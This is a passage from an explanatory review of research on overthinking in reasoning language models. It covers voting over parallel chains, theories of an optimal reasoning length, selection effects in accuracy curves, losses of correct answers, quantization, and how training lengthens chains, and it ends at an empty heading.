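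This is good evidence about the later decline, since a model whose answers no longer agree must be getting many of them wrong, but it is weaker evidence about the early gain. The darts player benefits from shaking because a dart can land on the bullseye by chance. The answer to a mathematics problem is usually one exact number, so a model that scatters its answers at random will almost never hit it. For accuracy on GSM8K to rise by five points, the model has to correct wrong answers on at least five problems in every hundred. A simpler explanation would be that the model rechecks its work and catches mistakes. This could also raise entropy, because some samples would contain the correction and others would not.

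### Many chains instead of one long one

A user can benefit from variation in a model's answers by asking the same question many times and taking the most common answer. *Does Thinking More always Help?* calls this parallel thinking and compares it with "Wait" at the same total number of tokens. On GSM8K, using about 16,000 tokens on one chain lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 11.8 points. Using them on separate chains and taking a vote raised it by 10.1 points. The model's usual chain was 385 tokens long, so 16,000 tokens were enough for about forty chains.

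Voting maintained or improved accuracy for all three models on all three benchmarks. But the single long chain was a weak baseline, because the model had never learned to reason for so long on such problems. The result shows that voting works better than repeatedly prompting a model to continue, and leaves open how voting compares with a model trained to use 16,000 tokens well. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers.

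If short chains are more often right, a vote can favor them. Hassid and colleagues start several chains at once, stop the rest once the first few finish, and take a vote among the finished chains. With three finished chains, this was more accurate than an ordinary vote at every token budget they tried, and up to 33% faster. With R1 and an average budget of 100,000 tokens per question, it was about 4 points more accurate. Using only the first chain to finish worked well with small budgets, but an ordinary vote overtook it in three of the four models as the number of chains grew.

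Hard questions still get more reasoning under this scheme, because even the first chains to finish take longer on them. Unlike a fixed token budget, the scheme therefore doesn't require knowing a question's difficulty in advance.

### Why there might be a best length

*When More is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why accuracy peaks at an intermediate length. A chain of thought divides a problem into steps. When there are few steps, each one is large and the model is likely to get it wrong. Adding steps makes each one easier, but every step is another chance to make a mistake that spoils the rest.

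Their basic example is a sum with T additions, which the model solves in N steps of equal size. Each step can go wrong in two ways:

1. The model sets up the step incorrectly, for example by miscopying the numbers that are still to be added. This happens with probability σ, which is higher for longer sums.
2. The model sets the step up correctly but gets its answer wrong. In the simplest version of the theory, this happens with probability T/(N × M). Here T/N is the number of additions in the step, and M measures the model's capability.

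The final answer is right only if every step is right, so the probabilities multiply:

accuracy = [(1 − σ) × (1 − T/(N × M))]^N

(The full formula also has a constant factor, which doesn't affect where the peak is.) Suppose T is 24, M is 30 and σ is 1%. The table shows what happens as the model uses more steps.

| Steps | Additions per step | Chance of a wrong answer in each step | Overall accuracy |
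|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 80% | 19.8% |
| 2 | 12 | 40% | 35.3% |
| 4 | 6 | 20% | 39.3% |
| 6 | 4 | 13.3% | 39.9% |
| 8 | 3 | 10% | 39.7% |
| 12 | 2 | 6.7% | 38.7% |
| 24 | 1 | 3.3% | 34.8% |

Accuracy peaks at six steps. To see why, take the logarithm of the formula and use the approximation ln(1 − x) ≈ −x − x²/2, which holds for small x:

ln(accuracy) ≈ −T/M − T²/(2NM²) − Nσ

The first term doesn't depend on the number of steps. The second is the cost of steps that are too large, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the cost of setting up more steps, and it grows with N. Their sum is smallest when:

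best N ≈ (T/M) / √(2σ)

For the example, this gives 0.8/0.141, or 5.7 steps. Wu and colleagues derive an exact solution, which gives 6.2.

The formula gives the paper's two main predictions. A stronger model needs fewer steps, so doubling M to 60 moves the peak to three steps and raises peak accuracy to 63%. A harder task needs more steps. With 48 additions, and σ doubled to 2% because the sum is twice as long, accuracy peaks at only 14%, with nine steps. Each of those steps covers about five additions instead of four.

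The theory assumes that one mistake anywhere ruins the answer. Wu and colleagues treat checking and backtracking as further ways of dividing up a problem and don't model them separately. But much of the extra text in a reasoning model's chain consists of checks, which can repair earlier mistakes. The theory therefore fits a chain that works straight through a problem better than one that stops to check its work.

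Wu and colleagues tested the theory on small models with the same design as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They trained the models from scratch on sums and could tell them how many additions to do in each step. On sums with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 95% with 6, 94% with 8, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. Because the researchers set the number of steps, this is clean evidence that extra steps can cause errors, at least in a tiny model that only adds. As the theory predicts, the best number of steps was higher for sums with more additions and lower for models with more layers.

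Wu and colleagues also tested ordinary Qwen2.5 chat models on 30 hard MATH problems, with 60 solutions of different lengths to each. The best length was 14 steps for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 4 for the one with 72 billion. The largest model's accuracy was as much as 40 points lower at the longest length than at the best one. This is probably an overestimate, because they chose the best length using the same solutions they scored it on, which favours lengths that happened to do well. None of these models writes the long, self-correcting chains of a reasoning model, and the study measured length in steps, while most others count tokens.

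*Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) reaches the same two conclusions from a different theory, in which long chains make a model more likely to overfit, or learn its training examples too closely and do worse on new ones. In its experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the best length increased steadily from GSM8K through the five levels of MATH.

### Reinforcement learning that shortens chains

The theory also predicts how reinforcement learning changes chain length. Suppose a model chooses among several lengths and is trained with an outcome reward. A length that leads to more right answers earns more reward on average, so the model learns to choose it more often. Wu and colleagues prove that, with small enough training steps, the model ends up always choosing the most accurate length, even though the reward doesn't depend on length.

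They observed this in the small models. One model had been trained on equal proportions of solutions of five different lengths. During 40 steps of reinforcement learning on sums with 24 additions, it moved steadily towards the 5-step solutions, which were the most accurate. These were also the shortest of the five, so the experiment can't show whether training would have stopped at the best length if shorter solutions had been available.

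When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model, on programming problems, its answers also became shorter on average as its accuracy improved, although they were only a few hundred tokens long to begin with. In the 2026 version of the paper, they conclude that reinforcement learning can correct a weakness of ordinary training, which often gives models of every size the same example chains.

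Reinforcement learning can also make chains longer. In the theory, a model moves towards the most accurate length from either side, so a model that starts with chains that are too short should write longer ones as it improves. DeepSeek reported this growth in R1-Zero, the version of R1 it trained by reinforcement learning alone. The proof covers only one kind of task. A model trained on both easy and hard questions would have to recognize how hard each one is before it could choose the best length for it.

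### Errors that grow along the chain

In Wu and colleagues' basic theory, steps of the same size are equally likely to go wrong at the start and end of a chain. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *The Deterministic Horizon* that later steps are more likely to go wrong because of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text when it produces each token. They say that as the chain grows, attention spreads over more text, and the model becomes less reliable at finding the earlier result it needs.

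Their main test is a puzzle in which the model must put a row of items into a given order by swapping neighbours. A program can work out the smallest number of swaps, which Guo and colleagues call the depth. They give the chance of an error at step d as:

error at step d = 0.02 + 0.001 × d

For GPT-4o, Guo and colleagues estimated a 3% chance of an error at the tenth step and 5% at the thirtieth. With errors growing this way, the chance of completing a chain without one is about 78% for 10 steps and 34% for 30. With a constant 2% error rate, the chance for 30 steps would be 55%. GPT-4o's measured accuracy was also 78% at depth 10 and 34% at depth 30, but this match is only limited evidence for growing errors, because the estimates were fitted to those measurements. A statistical test on 5,000 puzzles also favoured growing errors over constant ones. Accuracy fell below 50% at a depth of 22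 for GPT-4o and at depths between 19 and 31 across twelve models.

To separate the two explanations, Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 solutions of the ideal length. They predicted that accuracy would rise by at least 5 points if the model had failed because it chose the wrong length, but by less than 3 if the cause was a limit in its attention. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points. A prompt that encouraged longer reasoning added only about 1 point in each of the twelve models.

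The training result fits Guo and colleagues' account, but it doesn't count against Wu and colleagues' theory, because that theory doesn't predict the 5-point threshold. The threshold is Guo and colleagues' own estimate of what a rival explanation would imply. In Wu and colleagues' theory, too, accuracy can be low even at the ideal length if the task is too hard for the model, as in the example of the 48 additions, where the best length gives only 14%. Training on ideal lengths would help a model that often chooses the wrong length and do little for one that fails at every length. Guo and colleagues ran this test on a single small model, and they say both mechanisms probably contribute.

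Telling the models the correct depth gave a less clear result. It raised accuracy by 3.6 to 6.9 points, an average of 5.7, which is above the threshold Guo and colleagues set for the rival explanation. But accuracy remained far below the 76% to 94% the models reached when they could hand the puzzle to a search program.

The evidence that attention is the cause is indirect. In five models whose internals can be inspected, attention was more spread out where accuracy was lower, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.74. But both change with depth, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Guo and colleagues estimate that this spreading accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors. They attribute the rest to weaker attention to key earlier results, but they did not measure that weakening.

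A puzzle with a depth of 30 needs more swaps than one with a depth of 10, and finding the right swap may be harder at every step. The experiment therefore shows that accuracy falls as puzzles require longer solutions, not that a model does worse on the same puzzle because it reasons for longer.

Guo and colleagues limit their claim to tasks where a model must track an exact state through many changes, such as the variables in a running program. They expect longer reasoning to help on word problems like those in GSM8K, which need few sequential steps. Such attention limits therefore wouldn't explain why "Wait" eventually lowered accuracy on GSM8K, unless thousands of tokens of needless checking strain a model's attention as a long calculation does.

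## Is the extra reasoning what makes the answers wrong?

Accuracy can fall as chains get longer even when models never change their answers, because chains for easy questions finish early and drop out of the average. To find out whether models reason their way out of correct answers, researchers have to follow the same chains over time.

### How accuracy can fall when no answer changes

Suppose a researcher runs four chains and forces an answer from each after 1,000 tokens. Three answers are correct, so accuracy is 75%. Two of the three correct chains then finish. After 2,000 tokens, the researcher forces answers from the two chains still running and gets the same answers as before, one right and one wrong. Accuracy is now 50%, so a plot would show a drop of 25 points even though no answer changed.

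This example of the selection effect comes from Zhou and colleagues, in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. (They are a different team from the one that wrote *When More Thinking Hurts*, whose first author is also named Zhou.) They show how to split any such drop into two parts. Let M(T) be the accuracy of forced answers at length T, averaged over the chains still running at that length. For a later length T′:

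M(T′) − M(T) = change in answers + change in which chains remain

- **Change in answers** is the accuracy at T′ of the chains that reach T′, minus the accuracy of those same chains at T.
- **Change in which chains remain** is the accuracy at T of the chains that reach T′, minus the accuracy at T of all the chains that reach T.

In the example, the two remaining chains were 50% accurate at both lengths, so the effect of changed answers is 0. At 1,000 tokens, accuracy was 75% across all four chains but 50% for those two, so the effect of the change in which chains remain is −25 points.

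The curve can fall even if the answers get better. Suppose ten chains are running and eight have the right answer. Six of those eight finish, which leaves two right and two wrong. With more reasoning, one of the wrong chains reaches the right answer. Accuracy among the running chains has dropped from 80% to 75%. It fell 30 points when the six correct chains finished, then rose 25 points when the wrong answer was corrected.

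### Falling curves in six small models

Zhou and colleagues applied the formula to six reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote one chain of at most 4,096 tokens for each of several hundred MATH500 problems, and the researchers forced an answer every 512 tokens.

For the smallest model, trained on R1's output, 270 chains were still running after 2,048 tokens, and 56.7% of their forced answers were correct. After 4,096 tokens, 151 chains were still running and accuracy was 48.3%. The table breaks down the change in accuracy from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens for each model, in percentage points.

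| Model | Change in the curve | Change in answers | Change in which chains remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B Qwen model trained on R1's output | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| 7B Qwen model trained on R1's output | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| 8B Llama model trained on R1's output | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 3.8B | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

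In all six models, the chains that kept running improved on average. Accuracy fell in five of them only because the chains that finished had been more accurate than the rest. It didn't fall in the sixth, Qwen3.5-2B, a model from 2026.

The smallest model showed the same pattern on olympiad problems. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, its curve fell by 28.6 points between 4,096 tokens and the end, and the change in which chains remained explained more than the whole drop. The answers themselves improved by an estimated 7.9 points, but the margin of error ran from −4.4 to +21.8, so they may have stopped improving at these lengths.

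The token limit similarly distorts comparisons by length, because it cut off many of the longest chains. When Zhou and colleagues sorted the smallest model's chains by length, accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every additional 512 tokens. Among chains that were not cut off, it fell by only 2.4 points.

Zhou and colleagues go further and say that the declines in earlier papers come largely from which chains remain unfinished. Their measurements support this for curves that average over unfinished chains, but not every earlier study drew its curve that way. This selection effect can't explain declines when researchers add "Wait" to keep every chain going, because no chain drops out. It also can't explain the declines that Gema and colleagues found when they set the reasoning budget themselves, because they scored every question at every budget.

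### How often a model loses a correct answer

An average improvement can hide chains that got worse, so Zhou and colleagues looked at points where the forced answer was already correct and continuing could only do harm. In the smallest model's chains on MATH500, they found 379 that reached such a point within the first 2,048 tokens. They returned to the first one in each chain and had the model continue four more times.

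The new continuations ended in a wrong answer 3.6% of the time, so continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, with a margin of error from 2.2 to 5.2. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the correct answer.

The 379 points were chosen without looking at how the original chains had ended. For 12 of them, the original chain had ended in a wrong answer, and new continuations from those points kept the correct answer only 47.9% of the time. Continuations from the other points kept it 98% of the time. A researcher who studied only chains known to have gone wrong would therefore greatly overestimate how often continued reasoning loses a correct answer.

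The losses were concentrated in a few problems. In a larger test, the same model wrote 2,936 new chains, eight for each of 367 problems. In 100 of them (3.4%), it had a correct forced answer early on and ended with a wrong one. Ten problems accounted for 40% of these cases. On five problems, the model lost a correct answer in at least five of its eight attempts, which would practically never happen if the risk were the same for every problem.

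Continuing to reason also corrected some answers. In 249 of the 2,936 chains, the model gave no correct forced answer at the early checks but finished with the right one. On these problems, about two and a half times as many chains gained a correct answer as lost one.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to make the model abandon a correct answer. At 90 of the points, they inserted a sentence into the chain in which the model appeared to notice an error and conclude that the answer was a specific wrong number. When they forced an answer immediately, only 32.2% of answers were correct and 64.4% matched the wrong number. But when they let the model continue, 93.6% of its final answers were correct, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence.

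The model could therefore recover from a mistake in its own chain if it had room to continue. The result also shows that a forced answer depends heavily on the last few lines before the cut and may differ from the answer the model would eventually reach. This matters for every study that relies on forced answers.

### How much a perfect stopping rule could gain

Stopping a chain early improves accuracy only if the current answer is more likely to be right than the final one:

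gain from stopping = chance that the current answer is right − chance that the final answer will be right

Suppose two chains of reasoning each have a 50% chance of ending correctly. If stopped now, the first would be right 75% of the time and the second 25%, so stopping would raise accuracy by 25 points on the first and lower it by 25 points on the second. Some early-stopping methods train a small program to predict whether a chain will end correctly, but that prediction is 50% for both chains, so it can't be used to decide which one to stop.

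Watching the prediction over time doesn't help either. An accurate prediction already accounts for the chance that the model will later lose a correct answer, so it doesn't steadily decline when continuing is harmful. Zhou and colleagues prove this using a standard result in probability theory.

To find the most that early stopping could achieve, one test used an imaginary rule that is given the right answer and stops each chain at the first check where the forced answer matches it. The rule raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and it saved 39% of the tokens.

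The perfect rule's gains of 1.8 and 2.5 points each come from only two corrected answers, out of 110 test chains for the smaller model and 80 for the larger. The smaller model's full set of 367 chains gives a better estimate. Thirteen of those chains, or 3.5%, had a correct forced answer at some check but ended wrong, and a perfect rule would have corrected all thirteen.

A stopping rule used in practice can't know the right answer. Zhou and colleagues tried 44 settings of such rules on the smaller model, and none raised accuracy while using fewer tokens. Those that saved tokens lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 45.5 percentage points. For example, stopping when two consecutive forced answers agreed cut token use by 42%, but accuracy fell from 77.3% to 65.5%. The test puts methods designed to check after every reasoning step at a disadvantage, because answers were available only every 512 tokens.

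The paper is a preprint. It covers only six small models, all tested on mathematics problems with short answers. The smallest model lost no correct answers on AIME 2024, but 88% of its chains hit the token limit, and only 12 of 120 reached a correct answer early enough to lose it. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about long chains on very hard problems.

### Much larger losses in other studies

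Caldarella and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a similar imaginary rule, which stopped models that work with images at the first correct forced answer. Average accuracy rose by almost ten points, and the gain was up to 21% according to the paper's summary. On average, perfect stopping helped these models more than their training as reasoning models had.

The gains were larger for text-only models. On GPQA, Qwen3 scored 55.8% with its full chains and 77.9% with perfect stopping, while Intern-S1, an open model designed for scientific work, scored 64.4% and 84.7%. On AIME 2025, perfect stopping raised both models' accuracy by about 33 points, to 91.7% for Qwen3 and 72.2% for Intern-S1.

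By construction, the gain from this rule equals the share of chains that gave a correct forced answer at some point but ended wrong. The 22-point gain for Qwen3 on GPQA therefore means that about a fifth of its chains lost a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues found a rate of about 3% using almost the same definition.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* falls between the two. It cut each chain about every 256 tokens, generated sixteen answers at each cut, and compared the chain's accuracy at the best cut with its accuracy at the end. The table shows the average drop in accuracy across all six models and for one of them alone, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output that Zhou and colleagues also tested.

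| Test set | Average loss, six models (points) | Loss, 7B model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 12.4 | 15.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 17.0 | 25.6 |

In this study, the 7B model lost 2.8 points on MATH500, close to Zhou and colleagues' estimate of 2.5. It lost nine times as much on GPQA. Much of the disagreement between the papers therefore comes from the test sets. Models answer most MATH500 problems correctly and then keep those answers, so a study of MATH500 will find little harm from extra reasoning.

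### Why the estimates differ

The larger losses on GPQA and similar tests could mean that models abandon correct answers more often there. But the measurements also count as lost some answers that the model never really had.

**Lucky guesses.** GPQA questions have four options. Suppose a model has no idea which is right and makes three unrelated guesses when forced to answer at different points in the chain. The chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. If an earlier guess is correct and the final answer is wrong, a rule that looks for the first correct answer will count the chain as harmful overthinking, although the model never knew the answer.

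Caldarella and colleagues respond to this objection by comparing answer formats. Among the questions that the models solved at some point, 24% of those with free answers and 11% of those with multiple choice showed harmful overthinking. But the two kinds of question came from different mixtures of test sets, so the free-answer questions may have been harder. A model can also be lucky without guessing at random. If it considers four candidate numbers in turn, forcing it to answer along the way may produce each of them, and the question will count as solved even if the model had no way to identify the right one.

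Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing can't explain the 33-point gains. But the AIME results probably come from very few chains. Qwen3's scores all correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 12, and Intern-S1's to a whole number out of 18. Neither set of scores is possible for a single run on all 30 problems.

Caldarella and colleagues forced an answer at every line break. Qwen3's chains on AIME averaged 372 steps, so a typical chain had hundreds of chances to produce a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues checked most chains no more than eight times. When they checked 240 chains every 256 tokens instead of every 512, the number of lost answers rose from five to seven. Their figure of about 3% would probably have been higher if they had checked at every line break, which they didn't try.

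The measure in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* has a related weakness, because it picks the best of many noisy scores. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly wherever its chain is cut. With only sixteen answers per cut, some cuts will score above 50% by chance and others below it. An average chain in the study has about 33 cuts, and if their scores vary independently, the best will score about 75% on average. The measure would then show a loss of about 25 points, even though the model's chance of answering correctly never changed.

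The distortion is largest when a model is unsure and disappears when it is always right or always wrong. It would therefore inflate the loss on GPQA much more than on MATH500, which matches the table. Some of the loss on GPQA may still be real, but the figures are best read as upper limits.

With full reasoning, the models in the same study averaged 72.3%. If a perfect rule could choose a different stopping point for each chain, accuracy would rise to about 81%. If the rule had to choose one token limit per question and apply it to all sixteen chains, accuracy would rise to about 76%, a gain of about four points. A lucky streak at one stopping point should affect this second figure less, because each score behind it averages 256 answers.

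The potential token savings are larger. With a perfect token limit for each question, the models could match their full-reasoning accuracy using 35% of the tokens. If the only choice were whether to turn reasoning on or off for each question, they would need 71%.

All three studies use the answer key to decide where to stop, so that can't explain why their estimates differ. When Caldarella and colleagues stopped chains without using the key, once the answer had stayed the same for five steps, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. With two steps, it fell to 63.2%.

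They also report that the five-step rule raised the rate of harmful overthinking from 10.1% to 18.4%. If both figures describe the same chains, this is impossible under their own definition. Accuracy plus the harmful rate gives the share of chains that were correct at some point. Shortening the chains can't raise that share, because it only removes points at which a chain could be correct, yet the sum rises from 76.6% for the full chains to 82.7% with the rule. The drop in accuracy still shows that the rule didn't help.

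Models that look at pictures can abandon a right answer because they misread the picture, which can't happen on a text-only mathematics problem. Caldarella and colleagues used another language model to classify the errors in 4,842 reasoning chains that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Misreading the picture and faulty logic were the most common errors, and arithmetic errors were not the largest group for any model on any test set.

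In one case, the question was what would happen to a food chain if the gulls disappeared. The model first answered correctly that krill would decrease. It then changed its answer to herring, although it wrote in its own explanation that herring would increase.

Images can't be the main reason for the larger estimates, however, because Qwen3 and Intern-S1 lost at least as many answers on text alone.

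### Heavily compressed models

Developers often quantize a trained model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. This saves memory but makes the model less precise. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), a paper from Meta, tested how quantization affects five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

The effect was strongest in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output. At the usual 16 bits, it solved 85.6% of MATH500 with chains of about 5,200 tokens. After compression to 3 bits with the AWQ method, it solved 47.0%, and its chains averaged 23,400 tokens. Larger models lost less accuracy, with the 14-billion-parameter model losing 4 points on average under the same compression.

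The researchers then sorted the small model's wrong answers by cause, using GPT-5 as the judge after tuning its instructions until it agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. They counted an error as overthinking if the model had reached the correct solution in its chain but did not commit to it. The table shows the counts for 500 questions. (For the two middle rows, the totals follow from the reported accuracy.)

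| Version of the model | Wrong answers | Due to overthinking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 72 | 19 | 26% |
| 3-bit, GPTQ method | 142 | 39 | 27% |
| 4-bit, including intermediate values | 168 | 64 | 38% |
| 3-bit, AWQ method | 265 | 139 | 52% |

The paper's headline figure, that the model had reached the right answer in up to 52% of failures, comes from the last row, which is the most damaged version of the smallest model. With the other 3-bit method, overthinking errors doubled, but so did all other errors, so overthinking's share of the total hardly changed.

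The 19 overthinking errors in the top row are 3.8% of the 500 questions, which is close to Zhou and colleagues' finding that the same model lost a correct answer in 3.4% of its chains on MATH500. Meta's judge looked for solutions the model had written down, while Zhou and colleagues forced the model to answer, so the agreement between these different methods makes a figure of 3% to 4% more credible for this model.

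Zhou and colleagues also report that precision made no difference. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost a correct answer in 3.4% of its chains at 16 bits and 3.1% at 4 bits, and the 7-billion-parameter model had nearly the same rates at 4 and 8 bits. These results are compatible with Meta's. Zhou and colleagues never tested 3-bit versions, and Meta's researchers also found that accuracy and chain length barely changed when they compressed only the model's stored weights to 4 bits. The damage Meta found came with more aggressive compression and in chains that averaged more than 20,000 tokens, far above the 4,096-token limit in most of Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

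Across 28 combinations of model and compression method, the versions that lost the most accuracy also tended to write the longest chains. That correlation alone can't show which caused which, and both could result from damage that left the model unable to solve the problems.

To test whether the extra reasoning did harm, the researchers made the compressed models less likely to write words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". Compression had changed the models' choices most at these words and least at mathematical symbols. In the small model, making these words less likely removed up to 58% of the overthinking errors and raised accuracy by up to 14.2%. Making randomly chosen words less likely did not reduce the overthinking errors. So part of the accuracy a small model loses under severe compression does come from continuing to reason after reaching the right answer.

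## What in training makes models reason too long?

A reasoning model learns when to stop reasoning during training, which has several stages. In the first, pretraining, a base model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Many developers then use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, before or instead of reinforcement learning. Any of these stages could teach a model to reason for too long.

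Researchers usually suspect reinforcement learning, because an outcome reward does not depend on how long the model reasons. Zhai and colleagues claim to have proved that such a reward makes overthinking the best strategy for any model.

### A theorem about outcome rewards

Their proof treats reasoning as a series of steps. At each step, the model does one of three things:

- It tries to make progress, and the attempt succeeds with probability p.
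- It idles, which means that it writes text that makes no progress, such as a repeated check.
- It stops and gives its answer.

A question needs K successful attempts, and the answer is right if the model has made at least K of them when it stops. If T is the number of steps, training tries to maximize:

chance of a correct answer − λ × average T

Here λ is a penalty for each step, and an outcome reward is the case where λ is zero. The theorem is that with λ = 0, no model that stops after a finite number of steps on average can be optimal. The proof goes as follows:

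1. Take any model that stops after a finite number of steps on average.
2. Every attempt can fail, so there is some chance that all of them fail before the model stops. The model is therefore right less than 100% of the time.
3. Now change the model so that whenever it would stop with too few successes, it keeps trying until it has K.
4. Each new attempt has the same chance of success, so the changed model is certain to get there eventually. It is right 100% of the time, which means the original model wasn't optimal.

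The third step has a problem because it requires the changed model to track how many successes it has, and a model that can do this can stop as soon as it has enough, after at most K/p extra attempts on average. The changed model is therefore optimal and also stops after a finite number of steps, which the theorem rules out. The second step goes wrong for the same reason, since a model that can track its own progress never stops without a solution.

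The argument does work for a model that can't tell whether it has succeeded. Suppose a question needs two successes and each attempt has a 50% chance. A model that can see its progress stops at the second success, after four attempts on average, and is always right. A model that can't see it must choose the number of attempts in advance. It is right 69% of the time with four attempts, 96.5% with eight and 99.97% with sixteen. Another attempt always raises its accuracy, but the gain soon becomes tiny.

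Real models fall between these two cases. According to Hu and colleagues, researchers have found that a model's internal activity contains information about whether its answer is correct, but the model doesn't reliably use this information to decide when to stop. Training with an outcome reward does little to teach it to do so, because stopping early earns no extra reward.

This supports a weaker conclusion than the theorem's. An outcome reward neither discourages nor favours surplus text, so training can leave it in place. In the proof, longer chains do better because they contain more attempts to make progress, whereas most of the surplus on easy questions is repeated checking, which counts as idling.

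Zhai and colleagues also point out that their four models were trained differently but all wrote redundant chains, and they name the outcome reward as the one design choice the models share. However, all four models were also pretrained, and the study included no model trained with a length penalty for comparison.

### Can progress be lost?

The theorem also assumes that a model never loses a success. If it can lose one, there is a best length even for a model that can't see its progress. The last column of the table, which continues the example above, adds a 1% chance, at each attempt after the second success, that the model spoils its finished solution.

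| Attempts | Accuracy if progress is never lost | Accuracy with a 1% risk per extra attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68.8% | 68.0% |
| 8 | 96.5% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 93.1% |
| 16 | 99.97% | 88.6% |
| 32 | almost 100% | 75.5% |

Even a risk this small makes nine the best number of attempts. *When More is Less* assumes the opposite, that a single mistake ruins the answer, and so finds a best length that reinforcement learning moves towards.

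Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), a team from Soochow University and Huawei (not the one that studied underthinking), tested in *Re²* how well models recover from a bad start. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, and DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output and then further trained with reinforcement learning. They took chains that ended in a wrong answer, kept the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of each, and had the model continue from there. They compared its accuracy with that of fresh attempts at the same question.

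For most of these chains, keeping even the first 20% made the model much less accurate than starting again, and accuracy fell further as more of the chain was kept. Long chains were also more likely to contain a serious early mistake, such as a wrong approach, which the model rarely corrected in the additional tokens.

Wang and colleagues selected chains that had failed, so their experiment can't measure how often a model starts badly. But it shows that a model can do worse continuing from its own text than starting from scratch, which can't happen in the theorem. The assumption is closer to the truth on easier questions. On MATH500, for example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Zhou and colleagues studied lost a correct answer in only about 3% of its chains.

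### Token limits during training

If more reasoning were always better, something else would have to limit the length of a model's reasoning. Zhai and colleagues say this limit is the context window, which caps how much a model can write. A model that stopped only because of this cap would reason at length on every question, but R1 does not. When Zhai and colleagues sorted R1's answers to MATH500 by length, the shortest tenth averaged 141 words and the longest tenth averaged 4,525.

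Developers also set a lower cap on chain length during training, often several thousand tokens. This cap acts as a hidden length penalty, because a chain that reaches it before giving an answer earns no reward. Suppose a model can always solve a hard question, but needs 5,000 tokens on half its attempts and 12,000 on the other half. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, only the short chains earn a reward, so training makes them more likely. With a cap of 16,384, all the chains earn the same reward, so training has no effect on length.

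The token limit doesn't directly affect the length of reasoning on easy questions, where chains of 300 and 3,000 tokens both fit, so any change in length there must have another cause.

### Habits that spread from hard questions

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Anti-Length Shift* that answers can grow longer even on questions from which the model learns nothing. (This is not the Wu who is first author of *When More is Less*.) They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used to train R1. Under GRPO, a question that the model always gets right doesn't change the model, as in the earlier example of eight correct chains.

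Wu and colleagues picked out questions that the model already answered correctly on every sample at the start of training. As training continued, its answers to these questions grew longer. The same happened on test questions outside the training set. They call this "length shift".

Their explanation is that the model uses the same parameters to produce its reasoning chains for every question. On a hard question, where some chains succeed and others fail, words such as "wait" can lead the model to a correction that earns a reward. Training then makes these words more likely on all questions, including easy ones, and each one tends to start another stretch of reasoning.

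To test this, they counted how often about fifty "reasoning words" appeared in the model's answers as training went on. The count rose on easy questions, which the model always got right, and rose more on hard ones, which it got right less than 60% of the time. Answers got longer as the count rose.

The count is weaker evidence than the growth in length. The list contains "wait" and "hmm", but also "then", "so", "all" and "some", which appear in almost any text, so a longer answer would contain more of them whatever made it longer. Counting the words per thousand tokens would have been a better test. Better evidence comes from Meta's study of compressed models, in which making such words less likely removed many of the overthinking errors.

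Supervised fine-tuning from the same base model also lengthened answers to questions the model had already solved. This training uses no reward, so a reward can't be necessary for the increase in length. Learning to write long chains for some questions seems to be enough to make the model write longer ones for others.

The way reinforcement learning weights chains of reasoning directly affects their length. GRPO normally gives each chain equal weight, whatever its length. Some versions give each token equal weight instead, so a chain of 9,000 tokens influences the model thirty times as much as a chain of 300. When Wu and colleagues switched a 1.5-billion-parameter model to this version, its answers to AIME 2024 problems grew from 5,151 to 6,334 tokens, and accuracy fell from 52.2% to 49.5%. They attribute the growth to the larger influence of long chains. But long wrong chains also gain influence,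 and training makes those less likely, so it isn't obvious that this version should lengthen answers.

### Habits from pretraining

Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that a model already shows at least occasionally. Zhai and colleagues cite two papers which argue that models learn to reflect during pretraining, and a third which reports that reinforcement learning amplifies habits from pretraining.

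Hu and colleagues describe similar evidence from inside the models. Base models already contain the internal patterns that researchers associate with backtracking, and later training seems mostly to teach a model when to use them. In another study they summarize, reinforcement learning improved base models that already checked their work and backtracked, but it did little for models without these habits.

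Pretraining better explains where self-checking comes from than why models do too much of it. Ordinary chat models are also pretrained, yet Llama-3.3-70B wrote one solution per question in Chen and colleagues' tests. Later training must therefore determine how often a model checks its work.

Developers also have a reason to keep reflection in training data, even though much of it looks wasteful when the model is in use. Hu and colleagues report that reflection rarely changes a model's final answer, but that training on reasoning chains that contain it makes the model's first attempt more accurate.

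### Habits from a teacher

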